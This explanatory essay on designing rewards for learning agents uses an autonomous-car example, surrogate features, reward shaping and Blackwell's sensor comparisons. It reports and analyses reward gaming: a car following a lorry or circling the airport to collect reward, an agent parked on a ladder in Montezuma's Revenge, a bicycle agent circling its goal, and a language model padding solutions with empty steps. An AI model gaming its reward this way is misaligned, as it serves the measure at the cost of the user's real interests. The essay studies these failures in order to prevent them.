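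The designer cannot fix this by changing the rewards for smooth and rough rides. The ride is smooth with probability 1 behind the lorry, 0.9 on the motorway and 0.5 on the back road. If smooth rides earn more than rough ones, the car follows the lorry. If rough rides earn more, it takes the back road, and if both earn the same, all three options tie. No reward based on smoothness alone can make the car prefer the motorway to both alternatives, because its chance of a smooth ride lies between theirs.

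The reward needs another input, and either of two would do:

- **A fume sensor.** Now *x* includes both the smoothness of the ride and the presence of fumes. The designer sets *R*(smooth, fumes) = −5 and leaves the scores for clean air at −1 and −6.
- **The action itself.** Now *x* includes both the smoothness of the ride and whether the car followed a lorry. The designer sets *R*(smooth, behind a lorry) = −5 and leaves the other scores alone.

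With either change, following the lorry scores −5 and the car takes the motorway. Adding the action is easier because the car already has that information. But the score then applies to all lorries, so the car would avoid following an electric one too. A fume sensor would let it follow the electric lorry and also detect fumes from a bonfire by the road.

Medicine has the same problem, with higher stakes. According to *Model-free Approach to Evaluate a Censored Intermediate Outcome as a Surrogate* (2024), the most dangerous error is to conclude from a surrogate that a treatment helps when it does harm, perhaps fatally. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives a commercial example in which short-term engagement rises but fewer customers stay in the long run. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

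### A hidden common cause

The lorry harmed the passenger by a path that bypassed the car's only feature. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* shows that a surrogate can fail even without such a path, if a hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

Suppose half of the car's trips go past a tannery whose heavy traffic has broken up the road. The smell raises the chance of nausea on those trips from 0.1 to 0.6, and the bumps make nobody sick. At normal speed, those trips are rough and the others are smooth. A designer who collects data will find nausea on 60% of rough rides and 10% of smooth ones, and will set the rewards at −6 and −1, as before.

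But the car can also crawl, which makes every ride smooth. This makes the passenger late, which lowers her utility by 2 points, and the car counts this correctly because it can measure the delay with its clock. The car expects −3.5 at normal speed and −1 − 2 = −3 from crawling, so it crawls. The smell is just as bad at either speed, so the passenger's true expected utility is −3.5 at normal speed and −3.5 − 2 = −5.5 when the car crawls.

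*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* lists conditions that together rule out both kinds of failure:

- the action has no direct effect on the outcome, meaning none that bypasses the surrogate
- no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome
- no hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

In medicine, researchers can prevent hidden influences on the treatment by assigning it at random. A car's designer can prevent hidden influences on the car's action by adding to *x* all the observations the car used to choose it. It is much harder to be sure that nothing hidden connects the surrogate to the outcome, because the designer would have to know about the tannery.

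### Why the full record is always enough

Adding the action to *x* would fix the tannery problem too. Smooth rides at a crawl would score −3.5 before the penalty for lateness, and smooth rides at normal speed would still score −1, so the car would stop crawling. The designer would need to know only how often passengers got sick when the car crawled, not why crawling didn't help.

The proof that alignment is always possible relies on the fact that *x* can be "the full set of agent actions and observations", as Shapiro and Gervasio point out. If *x* already contains the action, learning the action adds no information, and structural alignment holds automatically.

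The car's record distinguishes every choice that the car can make deliberately. If the car can't tell a diesel lorry from an electric one, its record is the same whichever it follows, but it also can't make a policy of following diesel lorries.

On a real ride, the car makes thousands of decisions, each in response to what it has just observed, so the record becomes a long history *h* of observations and actions. To set *R*(*h*), the designer needs the probability, given *h*, of each hidden course of events *w*, such as the passenger slowly becoming ill. If these probabilities depended on the car's policy, the designer would need to know the policy before setting the reward that is supposed to determine it.

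Fortunately, they don't. The probability that *w* and *h* both occur is the product of two factors:

- the probability that the world produces *w* and the recorded observations, given the recorded actions
- the probability that the policy chooses the recorded actions, given the recorded observations.

The policy can respond only to what is in the record, so its factor is the same for every *w* that could have occurred alongside *h* and cancels when we compare one *w* with another. For example, one car might brake at an amber light because of a fixed rule and another because of a random choice. Once we know from the record that the light was amber and the car braked, we learn nothing more about the passenger's stomach from knowing why it braked. *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves a similar result for control systems. Given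 the full history of observations and control actions, beliefs about the hidden state do not depend on the control strategy.

The car can keep a *belief state* instead of the whole history. A belief state is the probability of each possible hidden state given everything observed so far, such as a 30% chance that the passenger is already queasy. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) explains that when a single controller has only a partial view of the system, the belief state is always a sufficient summary for choosing actions. *On Optimal Control of Discounted Cost Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses such beliefs much as the recipe does, creating a new objective by averaging over the part of the state that the agent can't observe.

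An employer usually cannot put an employee's actions into the contract like this, and economists often build that difficulty into their models. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the random part of the principal's reward is independent of the agent's action once the next state is known. This is the same kind of relation as structural alignment, but its purpose is the opposite. It keeps the principal from basing the agent's pay directly on the action, because doing so would make the contract much easier to design. A carmaker, by contrast, can log everything the car does and score those actions however it likes.

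As a proof that a suitable reward exists, this argument is close to trivial. If *x* is the full record, the designer has to know how much utility to expect after every possible record, which is a large part of the problem the user wanted to delegate. A record of only ten readings, with ten possible values each, can take ten billion forms. The argument's practical value is that designers can learn from it what to look for in a shortcut. Using smoothness in place of the full record reduces the ten billion scores to two, and those two are enough when structural alignment holds. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that without good surrogate features, the work of assessing the reward can become very large.

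### When a correct reward becomes wrong

The designer who set *R*(smooth) at −1 may have measured it accurately. If the test cars never followed lorries, only one smooth ride in ten would have ended in nausea. The score became wrong because the car's behaviour changed.

When *x* leaves out the action, the expected utility given *x* is an average over the actions that could have led to *x*:

E[*U*(*y*) given *x*] = Σ P(*a* given *x*) × E[*U*(*y*) given *x* and *a*],

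where the sum now runs over the actions. The last term describes the world, but P(*a* given *x*), the chance that a particular action led to this reading, depends on the car's policy. Suppose the car divides its trips between the lorry and the motorway.

| Share of trips behind the lorry | Expected utility of a smooth ride |
|---|---|
| none | −1.0 |
| 10% | −1.4 |
| 50% | −3.1 |
| all | −5.0 |

The car maximises a reward that was correct at the top of the table, and doing so moves it to the bottom, where that reward is wrong. Measuring again does not help. If the designer now sets *R*(smooth) to −5 and leaves *R*(rough) at −6, the lorry scores −5 and the motorway −5.1, so the car keeps following lorries.

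Companies that use short-term data to predict which customers will stay face a similar risk. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) assumes that short-term measures relate to long-term retention and revenue in the same way in historical data as in a new experiment. It notes that this assumption fails if the intervention itself changes the relation. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) deals with a similar dependence when two controllers share only some of their information. Beliefs based on the shared part generally depend on the rules both controllers have been following, so the paper adds an assumption that removes this dependence. A reward based on the agent's full record needs no such assumption, because the policy cancels out.

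### The "be all you can be" guarantee

Shapiro and Gervasio call the main consequence of alignment the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the user knows this before the agent is deployed to learn from its environment.

A passenger normally has to decide whether to trust a car based on its record, which is little help with a new car or one that is still learning. The guarantee concerns the car's objective, so it gives her a reason to trust the car before anyone has seen how it drives. If the car later discovers a way of driving that no designer imagined and that raises its expected reward, her expected utility will rise by the same amount.

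But the best an agent can do with its senses may be very poor. Consider a car with no sensors, whose *x* contains only its choice of route. The recipe gives it −1.5 for the motorway, −3.5 for the back road and −5 for following the lorry. The car therefore takes the motorway and is fully aligned, even on a day when the motorway is flooded and it drives into the water. The guarantee sets no minimum standard for the ride, and how much the user loses through missing sensors is a separate question. The guarantee also does not cover how well the car drives while it is still learning, or the safety of a cyclist if that safety does not enter the passenger's utility.

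The proof shows that the right score exists, but the designer still has to find it, and the Cruise crash shows how much that depends on what the designer knows. A reward based on the car's full record, including the camera images of the woman's legs and the wheel data, would have given driving on a very low score. But to set that score, somebody would have had to know in advance that this combination of images and wheel readings probably meant a person was under the car.

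### What the proof takes for granted

The recipe starts from a known utility *U*, so any mistake in *U* carries over into *R*, and it is not obvious that every user has a *U* to copy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some of a person's values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. It also argues that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. It proposes instead to align AI systems with standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. The objection from incommensurable values is weaker for a choice between comfort and punctuality, which people trade off whenever they decide how to travel, than for a choice where the passenger must say how many minutes of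 her time are worth a slightly higher risk to a cyclist.

The recipe also needs probabilities, and the user's may be wrong. Suppose the passenger wrongly believes that back roads prevent carsickness. If the designer uses her beliefs, the car will take back roads, as she prefers, and she'll be sick more often. If the designer uses medical data, the car will serve her better but will sometimes choose a road she would have rejected. Defining functional alignment by the action "preferred by the user" doesn't settle which of these cars is aligned. It's also unclear who could supply the probabilities, since that person would have to understand both the car's readings and the passenger's concerns.

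Small errors in the reward do only limited damage. If *R*(*x*) is never wrong by more than half a point for any action, the car can overrate the action it chooses and underrate the best action by at most half a point each, so its choice is at most one point worse than the best. But this limit holds only if the score is nearly right in every situation the car could bring about, even ones that never came up in testing. In the example, the car went behind the lorry, the only place where the score for a smooth ride was wrong by four points.

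Another error comes from adding up rewards over time, as Shapiro and Gervasio's driving agent does. The reward for each moment must then measure how good that moment is, not how promising it looks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds that common methods of learning rewards from people tend to confuse the two, giving high rewards to states from which a person expects good things later, even if nothing good happens in those states. Suppose arriving at the airport is worth 10 points to a passenger, but she is so relieved when the car joins the motorway that she rates that moment at 8. A car that adds up its rewards could leave at each junction and rejoin, collecting 8 points each time and making her miss her flight.

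Nausea adds a further difficulty because it builds up over time. Ten minutes of bends can leave the passenger ill on a straight road, so the car cannot tell how she feels from the current jolts alone. For reward to equal utility at each step, *x* has to include some of the recent past or a belief about her present condition.

Finally, the proof assumes that the car finds the action with the highest expected reward, which requires accurate predictions, such as how often the motorway is smooth. With an aligned reward, any shortfall in expected reward is an equal shortfall in the user's expected utility, so a car that comes within half a point of the best possible reward also comes within half a point of the best possible utility, both in expectation.

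### Which agent should the user choose?

Shapiro and Shachter end their paper with several distinctions that let a user rank agents by the expected quality of their behaviour. The definitions of alignment imply a partial ranking. Among aligned agents that serve the same utility with the same sensors and actions, the user should choose the best optimiser, and the difference in expected reward equals how much better off she will be. An extra sensor or action cannot lower the best result an aligned agent can achieve, provided the designer updates the reward to include it, because the agent can ignore it.

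These rules can reverse when the agent is not aligned. A car whose only feature is smoothness follows the lorry if it maximises its reward perfectly, which gives the passenger an expected utility of −5. Picking one of the three options at random would give her about −3.3, and the perfect optimiser gave her −1.5 before the lorry became an option. A more capable car is a safe choice for her only if its reward is aligned with her utility.

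## How is such a reward built, and what did it do in a simulated car?

Given the existence proof, Shapiro and Gervasio's method for building the reward has two steps. The designer first equips the agent with surrogate features, then runs a series of assessments in which the user and the agent face the same situations. The user's judgements supply the expected utilities that the recipe requires.

### Putting a price on a jolt

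For the ride to the airport, time to impact could stand in for danger, the difference from target speed for lateness, and jerkiness for nausea. Suppose the car rates jerkiness from 1 to 5, and the passenger takes 20 rides that it rates 3. She feels fine on 14 of them, queasy on four and sick on two. If queasiness costs her 5 points and sickness 20, her average is

(4 × −5 + 2 × −20) / 20 = −3,

so the designer sets *R*(jerkiness 3) at −3.

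The designer also has to find out how bad sickness is compared with a missed flight. Decision analysts do this by asking people to choose between gambles. If missing the flight counts as −100 points, and the passenger would accept up to a 20% chance of missing it to be sure of not getting sick, then sickness counts as −20 points.

Without good surrogates, there are far too many of these questions to answer. The learning car in the freeway simulator could sense six neighbouring cars. If each one is either absent or moving slower, faster or at the same speed, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible situations. At one judgement a minute, the passenger would need more than 68 hours to judge them all. If the designer also sorts the gaps to the cars directly ahead and behind into five sizes, each of those two cars is either absent or in one of 3 × 5 = 15 combinations of speed and gap, which makes 16 possibilities.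 The other four cars still have four possibilities each, so the total rises to 16 × 16 × 4⁴ = 65,536 situations.

Most of these differences matter to her only through danger and discomfort. With two surrogates, time to impact and jerkiness, at five levels each, there are only 25 combinations. If their effects add, meaning that a jolt bothers her equally however close the next car is, the designer can score each surrogate separately and add the two scores, which takes about ten judgements.

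The designer should check that the effects add. Suppose the user gives −4 to a smooth ride with a car close behind and −3 to a jerky ride on an empty road. If the effects add, she would give −7 to a jerky ride with a car close behind. If she gives it −12, because jolts frighten her in heavy traffic, the designer needs her judgement on more of the 25 combinations.

### Circling the airport

Some surrogates are only signs that something good will probably happen later. Being near the airport has no value to the passenger in itself, but it makes her more likely to catch her flight.

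Suppose catching a flight is worth 10 points to a passenger and missing it is worth nothing. She has a 50% chance of catching it when she leaves home, 80% once the car reaches the motorway and 90% once it reaches the ring road around the airport. Her expected utility is therefore 5, then 8, then 9. These numbers are correct, but if a designer gives them to the car as rewards at every step, the car will learn to keep driving instead of arriving, because each extra step adds more reward.

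| Ride | Reward for each place | Reward for each change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the terminal, in time | 8 + 9 + 10 = 27 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Ten extra laps of the ring road, flight missed | 8 + 9 + (10 × 9) + 0 = 107 | 3 + 1 + 0 − 9 = −5 |

The right-hand column removes the fault by paying only for changes in expected utility. If *V*₀ is her expected utility at the start and *V*ₙ is her utility at the end, the payments add up to

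(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + … + (*V*ₙ − *V*ₙ₋₁) = *V*ₙ − *V*₀.

All the values between *V*₀ and *V*ₙ cancel in the total. The car can't change *V*₀, so it can raise its total only by raising *V*ₙ. A mistake about the value of being on the ring road would also cancel, because the car would lose on leaving whatever it had gained on arriving. The final value must be right, so someone has to check whether she caught the flight.

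Discomfort needs different treatment. A minute of feeling ill is bad in itself, so the designer should charge the car for every such minute.

Designers often keep a reward for the final result and add smaller rewards for progress, because an agent that gets no reward until it reaches the airport may take a very long time to find it. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. The added rewards must be changes in some score, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that in tasks that end, the score must be zero at every ending. *TACO* (2026) gives a short proof that the added rewards then sum to minus the starting score, whatever the agent does. The best policy therefore stays the same even if the score is badly wrong.

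An alternative is to give the car a bonus only the first time it joins the motorway, so that it has no reason to keep leaving and rejoining. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus like this can still change which course of action scores best. For example, the car might take the motorway on a day when the back road is faster.

Many learning agents also *discount*, meaning that they count later rewards for less than earlier ones. This brings back a form of the trap. A setback costs the agent points now, while the points for recovering come later and count for less, so an agent that has nearly finished a risky task may do best by stopping there. The remedy is to discount the next value as well. If a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, with γ a little below 1, the payment should be

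γ*V*(next) − *V*(now).

Each value in between is then added once and subtracted once at the same weight, and cancels as before.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robo-Dopamine* on real robots doing jobs such as inserting parts and completing circuits. A model used camera images to estimate progress on each job. With the correct form of reward, the robots succeeded 85.0% of the time on three tasks. Without it, they tended to reach a state that was good enough and stay there, so they succeeded 41.3% of the time.

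Giving correct rewards still depends on what the cameras can see. Tan and colleagues also had their model judge the outcomes of 180 attempts. It judged 83.9% correctly with one camera view and 92.8% with several. The extra views helped because a robot's hand could block one camera's view of the object it was holding.

The same problem occurs in training language models. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for the right answer and for each reasoning step that a second model approved. The small model learned to pad its solutions with steps that added nothing, some of them only a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy fell below that of a model trained on right answers alone. Basing the step reward on the difference between neighbouring steps limited the total reward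 and made training stable.

But rewarding changes can make rewards scarce. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) found that the estimated chance of success stays the same over most steps of an argument, so most steps get no reward and the model learns slowly. Its solution is to look a few steps ahead for the next real change and give the earlier steps some of the credit. A long stretch of clear motorway on the way to the airport would raise the same difficulty.

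### Means taken as ends

So far the designer has known which surrogates were only means to an end, but a car that learns its reward from people's choices has to infer this itself.

In the usual method, people watch pairs of short clips and say which they prefer. The method assumes that they compare only what happens within the clips. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. The robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, but a person will prefer the clip in which it moves towards the treasure. Under the method's assumption, this choice can only mean that the person values the squares near the treasure for their own sake.

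*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that this confusion can be total. If each clip shows a single move and people choose based on what they expect to happen next, then with enough data the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes immediate reward and long-run value.

Even a small amount of confusion can be disastrous. The paper gives an example with three states: a waiting area, a stepping stone and a goal. The goal is worth 100 points, but the agent can reach it only about once in 100 steps because it must spend so long in the waiting area. Each visit to the stepping stone loses it 1 point. An agent that keeps returning to the goal averages about 1 point a step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the stepping stone 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's value, the agent maximizes that reward by staying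 on the stepping stone for ever. It then loses 1 point a step under the true reward, which is the worst any policy could do.

This happens because the agent can't return often to the state that people really want, but can easily stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards it. In the example, arriving at the airport ends the ride, but the car can keep circling the ring road.

The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, but similar things have happened in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving. If it had lost as much reward for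 moving away as it gained for moving closer, a full circle would have earned it no net reward.

A better model of people's choices could help. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus those they expect afterwards. If people choose this way, an agent can work out their goals even when their expectations are wrong. A car could then learn that the passenger who believes back roads prevent carsickness wants to avoid getting sick, rather than that she likes back roads.

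Van Roy points out that a person may represent a situation differently from the agent, so the agent has to learn the person's states as well as the rewards the person gives them. Shapiro and Gervasio leave the states to the designer, who chooses the surrogates by hand. Later methods try to add the missing features automatically.

### Four drivers on one freeway

Shapiro and his colleagues tested whether changing a reward would change how an agent behaves. They wrote their agents in Icarus, a programming language for agents that learn from experience. The simulator ran several hundred cars around an endless three-lane freeway with no entrances or exits. Every car but one followed fixed rules. The learning car had six actions:

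- speed up by two miles per hour
- slow down by two miles per hour
- cruise at the current speed
- change lanes to the left
- change lanes to the right
- brake in an emergency, which instantly slowed it enough to avoid hitting the car in front.

A written plan limited which of these actions the car could consider. At each moment, the car checked for an imminent collision and braked if it found one. If there was a slower car ahead, it could cruise, slow down or change lanes, but not speed up. Otherwise it adjusted its speed towards its target, then dealt with any faster car coming up behind. The reward mattered only where the plan left a choice. The car estimated the long-run reward of each option from its current readings and improved these estimates as it drove.

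In Shapiro and Langley (2002), *Separating Skills from Preference*, four versions of the car had the same plan but different rewards.

| Driver | Reward | Driving it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | loses points for straying from target speed | followed other cars closely |
| Safe | gains points for longer times to impact, ahead and behind | kept the longest following distance and strayed furthest from target speed |
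| Goldfish | loses points for speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes | kept the shortest following distance and cut in front of faster cars least often |
| Reckless | gains points for shorter times to impact, loses points for straying from target speed | sought near misses |

The rewards clearly affected how the car drove. Aligning them would be of little use otherwise.

The goldfish driver followed other cars more closely than any of the other drivers did, even though its reward sounds good for a passenger who gets carsick. Shapiro and Gervasio compare this to cruise control, where a driver who avoids changing speed gradually gets closer to the car in front. The reward did not include distance, so it did not discourage following closely. The simulator's emergency brake prevented a crash by slowing the car instantly, which no real car can do. A designer who asked a carsick passenger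 only about manoeuvres would have missed that she also cares about following distance.

The plan protected other cars from the reckless driver in the same way, since the car could look for near misses but couldn't ram the one ahead. Fixed rules like these limit the harm from a bad reward, but they also limit the benefit from a good one, because the car can't choose an action the plan rules out, even if the passenger would prefer it.

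### Twenty-four choices instead of 20,000

In an earlier experiment, Shapiro, Langley and Shachter (2001) kept the reward the same and changed the plan. One agent used the structured plan described above, and the other used a flat plan that allowed every feasible action in every situation.

The flat plan contained more than 20,000 situation-action pairs, and the structured plan contained 24. The agent with the structured plan learned about 100 times faster and was still earning more reward after 250,000 rounds of learning. The researchers had expected it to end up with a lower reward, since its plan ruled out many possible ways of driving. The flat agent had more policies to choose from but failed to find the better ones in a reasonable time.

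Learning speed matters for alignment because the "be all you can be" guarantee doesn't cover the learning period. An aligned car that needs 100 times as much practice would give its passengers many more bad rides before it learned to drive well. The faster learning required people to write the structured plan by hand, using what they already knew about driving.

These experiments tested whether rewards shape behaviour and how fast an agent learns. They did not measure alignment with a real user. The researchers invented the four reward functions and had no passenger whose utility they could compare with the car's reward. The safe driver's long following distance shows that it responded to its reward, but not whether a passenger would have liked the ride.

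### Learning from the back seat

In 2003, Shapiro and Gervasio proposed adding a passenger as the next step. The car would drive as usual, and the passenger would call out "Slow down!" or "Go around that guy!" from the back seat whenever they disagreed with it. The car would obey if its plan allowed the action, and would learn from the correction so that the passenger had to speak up less often.

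The method came from INCA, an earlier program that helped people schedule responses to hazardous material spills. INCA showed its users several possible schedules and adjusted its scoring to fit the ones they chose. The car would adjust its estimates of long-run value to fit its user's choices in much the same way.

For example, suppose the car measures how close the next vehicle is on a scale *c* from 0 to 5. It values cruising at 5 + 0.5*c* and slowing down at 3 + *c*, so it slows down only when *c* is above 4. At *c* = 3, cruising scores 6.5 and slowing down 6, and the passenger says "Slow down!" A simple learning rule raises the numbers for slowing down and lowers those for cruising, changing the multiplier of *c* most because *c* was large at the time:

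- cruise: 4.95 + 0.35*c*, which is now 6
- slow down: 3.05 + 1.15*c*, which is now 6.5.

After one correction, the car slows down whenever *c* is above about 2.4. It still cruises when the road ahead is clear.

This design avoids the airport trap. A passenger who says "Slow down!" means that slowing down will lead to a better ride. The car treats this as a judgement about long-run value, so it isn't rewarded for every moment it spends going slowly.

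The car can explain a correction only with the features it has. If the passenger says "Slow down!" because the bends are making her ill, and the car has no feature for bends, it may conclude that she wants more distance from the vehicle ahead. It will then stay farther back on straight roads but still take bends too fast.

Shapiro and Gervasio proposed to measure disapproval by the probability of a correction over a moving window of driving time, and to give passengers a questionnaire as well. The questionnaire would be important, because a passenger may stop correcting the car when she falls asleep or gives up. They made four predictions:

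- Corrections would become steadily less likely as the car gained experience with the passenger.
- The rate would level off at a floor set by the best driving the car's plan allowed.
- The car would get there after an acceptably small number of corrections.
- Giving the car more parameters for estimating value would lower the floor, but the car would take longer to reach it.

They also expected this to work faster than asking passengers for numerical ratings. After a low rating, the car has to work out which of its recent actions was at fault, while "Slow down!" identifies both the action and the correction.

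## How much does the user lose when the agent cannot sense something that matters?

A missing sensor can harm the user in two ways. Even a perfectly aligned agent may lack a fact it needs, and then it has to choose the action that works best on average. The user can lose far more if the agent's reward also leaves out something the user cares about, because the agent may sacrifice that thing for a small gain in something the reward includes.

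### What an ice sensor is worth

Suppose the road is icy on one ride in ten. The passenger loses 100 points on average if the car drives fast on ice, and 5 points in lost time if it drives slowly when there is no ice. She loses nothing if it drives slowly on ice or fast on a clear road.

| Policy | Ice (chance 0.1) | No ice (chance 0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | −100 | 0 | −10 |
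| Always slow | 0 | −5 | −4.5 |
| Slow only on ice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car without an ice sensor cannot follow the policy in the bottom row. If it is aligned, it always drives slowly, and the passenger expects to lose 4.5 points a ride. A perfect sensor would reduce the loss to zero, so it is worth 4.5 points a ride to her.

A sensor is worth something only if its readings change what the car does. The car should drive fast only when the chance of ice is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Suppose a sensor detects half of all ice and gives a false alarm on 5% of clear roads. When it gives no alarm, the chance of ice is still about 5.5%, so the car should drive slowly whatever the reading, and the sensor is worth nothing. A sensor that detects 90% of ice, with false alarms on 10% of clear roads, would cut the expected loss to 1.45 points and so be worth 3.05 points.

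A sensor's value also depends on the user. A passenger who doesn't mind arriving late loses nothing when the car always drives slowly, so even a perfect ice sensor is worth nothing to her.

### When one sensor is better for everyone

A designer would like to know which of two sensors is better without working out every passenger's utility. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) studies when this is possible. Blackwell's theorem uses the idea of a *garbling*. Sensor B is a garbling of sensor A if someone who saw only A's readings could produce readings like B's by adding noise. For example, a thermometer reading rounded to the nearest ten degrees is a garbling of the original reading.

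*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern form of the theorem, in which three conditions are equivalent:

- B is a garbling of A.
- Every decision strategy that is possible with B is also possible with A.
- Every user expects to do at least as well with A as with B, whatever the decision, the user's utility and the user's prior beliefs.

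If sensor B is a garbling of sensor A, B can't be better, because a car with A could add noise to its readings and then behave exactly like a car with B. It is harder to prove the converse, that if B is not a garbling of A, B is strictly better for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this geometrically. If B allows a strategy that A does not, a flat surface separates that strategy from all the strategies A allows, and the numbers that define the surface can serve as the payoffs of a decision that favours B.

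In 1951, Blackwell could prove the converse only for a world with two possible states, such as ice and no ice. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

For many pairs of sensors, neither is better for every decision. Suppose one sensor detects all ice but gives false alarms on 40% of clear roads, while another never gives a false alarm but detects only 60% of ice. Neither is a garbling of the other. The car might use either sensor to choose its speed, with the losses given above, or to decide whether to cancel the trip. Suppose cancelling when there is no ice loses 100 points because the passenger misses her flight, and travelling on ice loses 20.

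| Sensor | Worth when choosing a speed | Worth when deciding whether to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Detects all ice, many false alarms | 2.7 | 0 |
| Detects 60% of ice, no false alarms | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The sensor with many false alarms is useless for cancelling trips because an alarm means only a 22% chance of ice, which isn't enough to justify missing a flight. The designer therefore has to know what the car will use the sensor for and how much the passenger minds each kind of mistake.

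Blackwell also proved that replacing a sensor with a more informative one still helps, or at least does no harm, when the agent has other sensors whose readings are independent of both the old sensor and the new one. Independence matters because a car with a good camera, for example, gains little from a second camera that the same glare will blind, and might gain more from a mediocre road thermometer.

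### Teaching risk

Blackwell's theorem assumes that whoever receives the readings uses them to maximise the user's utility. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied an agent that can't do this because its reward can depend only on some of what the user cares about. The user's true reward in state *s* is a weighted sum of *k* features:

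*R*(*s*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₖ*φ*ₖ(*s*),

with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The agent receives *Aφ*(*s*) instead of the features *φ*(*s*). Here *A* is a matrix, a table of numbers in which each row defines one of the agent's readings. With two features, the row (1, 0) gives a reading of the first feature alone, and the row (1, 1) gives only their sum.

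Some changes in the features leave all the agent's readings the same. Mathematicians call the set of these changes the *kernel* of *A*. The *teaching risk*, *ρ*, is the largest effect that such an undetectable change can have on the user's reward, if the change has a length of at most 1:

*ρ* = the maximum of *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ, over every *v* in the kernel with length at most 1.

If we picture the weights as an arrow of length 1, the teaching risk is the length of the arrow's shadow on the kernel, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. A risk of 0 means no undetectable change affects the user's reward. A risk of 1 means the agent's readings contain no information about the combination of features the user cares about.

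Suppose a passenger gives punctuality a weight of 0.8 and comfort a weight of 0.6.

| The car's only reading | Undetectable change of length 1 | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| punctuality | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| comfort | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| punctuality + comfort | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.14 |
| 4 × punctuality + 3 × comfort | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 |

The car does better with a rough mixture of both features than with an exact measurement of only one. In the bottom row, the reading is the passenger's reward multiplied by five, so the car needs nothing else.

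Haug and colleagues used the teaching risk to limit how much the user can lose when an agent learns from demonstrations. They described each policy by its feature totals, meaning the expected sum of each feature over time, with later moments discounted. The agent tries to match the totals of the user's demonstrations, as far as its readings allow. If it gets within *ε* of them, their Theorem 1 guarantees that

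difference in true reward < *ε*/*σ* + *ρD*.

Here *D* is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and *σ*, which corrects for the scale of the readings, is the smallest factor by which *A* multiplies the length of a change at right angles to the kernel. In words, the user's loss is less than the agent's copying error, corrected for scale, plus the teaching risk times the range of possible behaviour.

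For example, suppose the passenger demonstrates a ride with totals of 5 for punctuality and 5 for comfort. A car that measures only punctuality copies it with totals of 5 and 2. The car's readings for the two rides match perfectly, so *ε* can be as small as we like, but the passenger loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. This is the teaching risk (0.6) times the distance between the two rides (3), which is the most she could lose at that distance.

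### Why the best demonstration can be a bad one

Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, whose rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent can sense only whether it is in the middle cell. Since the middle cell has no effect on the user's reward, the teaching risk is 1.

The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two cells. But the agent's average reading would be the same if it did this at the left-hand end. The user could instead demonstrate a more modest policy, moving back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right. The table shows the average reward per step once the agent has settled into each pattern.

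| Demonstration | Reward if the agent copies it correctly | Reward if it copies the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| The two cells at the right-hand end | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| The middle cell and the one to its right | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The modest demonstration is safer because the agent can't go as far wrong. But it is better only in the worst case. If the agent were equally likely to learn the right policy or its mirror image, both demonstrations would give an average reward of zero.

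Haug and colleagues proved that when the teaching risk is above zero, no reward that is a weighted sum of the agent's readings makes the user's best policy optimal, except one that is zero everywhere. This is consistent with Shapiro and Shachter's proof that a suitable reward always exists, because their proof allows the reward to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. In the five-cell world, the user could reward each move to the right. The agent would then go right whenever it could, step back when it reached the end, and go right again, which is the user's best policy.

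Haug and colleagues also assume that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In a small world with a finite number of states, that set has corners, and a policy at a corner can remain the best even if the reward is slightly wrong.

### Choosing which feature to add

If demonstrations aren't enough, the user can give the agent another feature, for example by installing a sensor in a car. Haug and colleagues assume a fixed list of possible additions, since otherwise the user could supply the true reward as a feature and reduce the teaching risk to zero. Their method, TRGREEDY, calculates the risk after each possible addition and picks the feature that lowers it most. The agent then learns from demonstrations again, and the process repeats.

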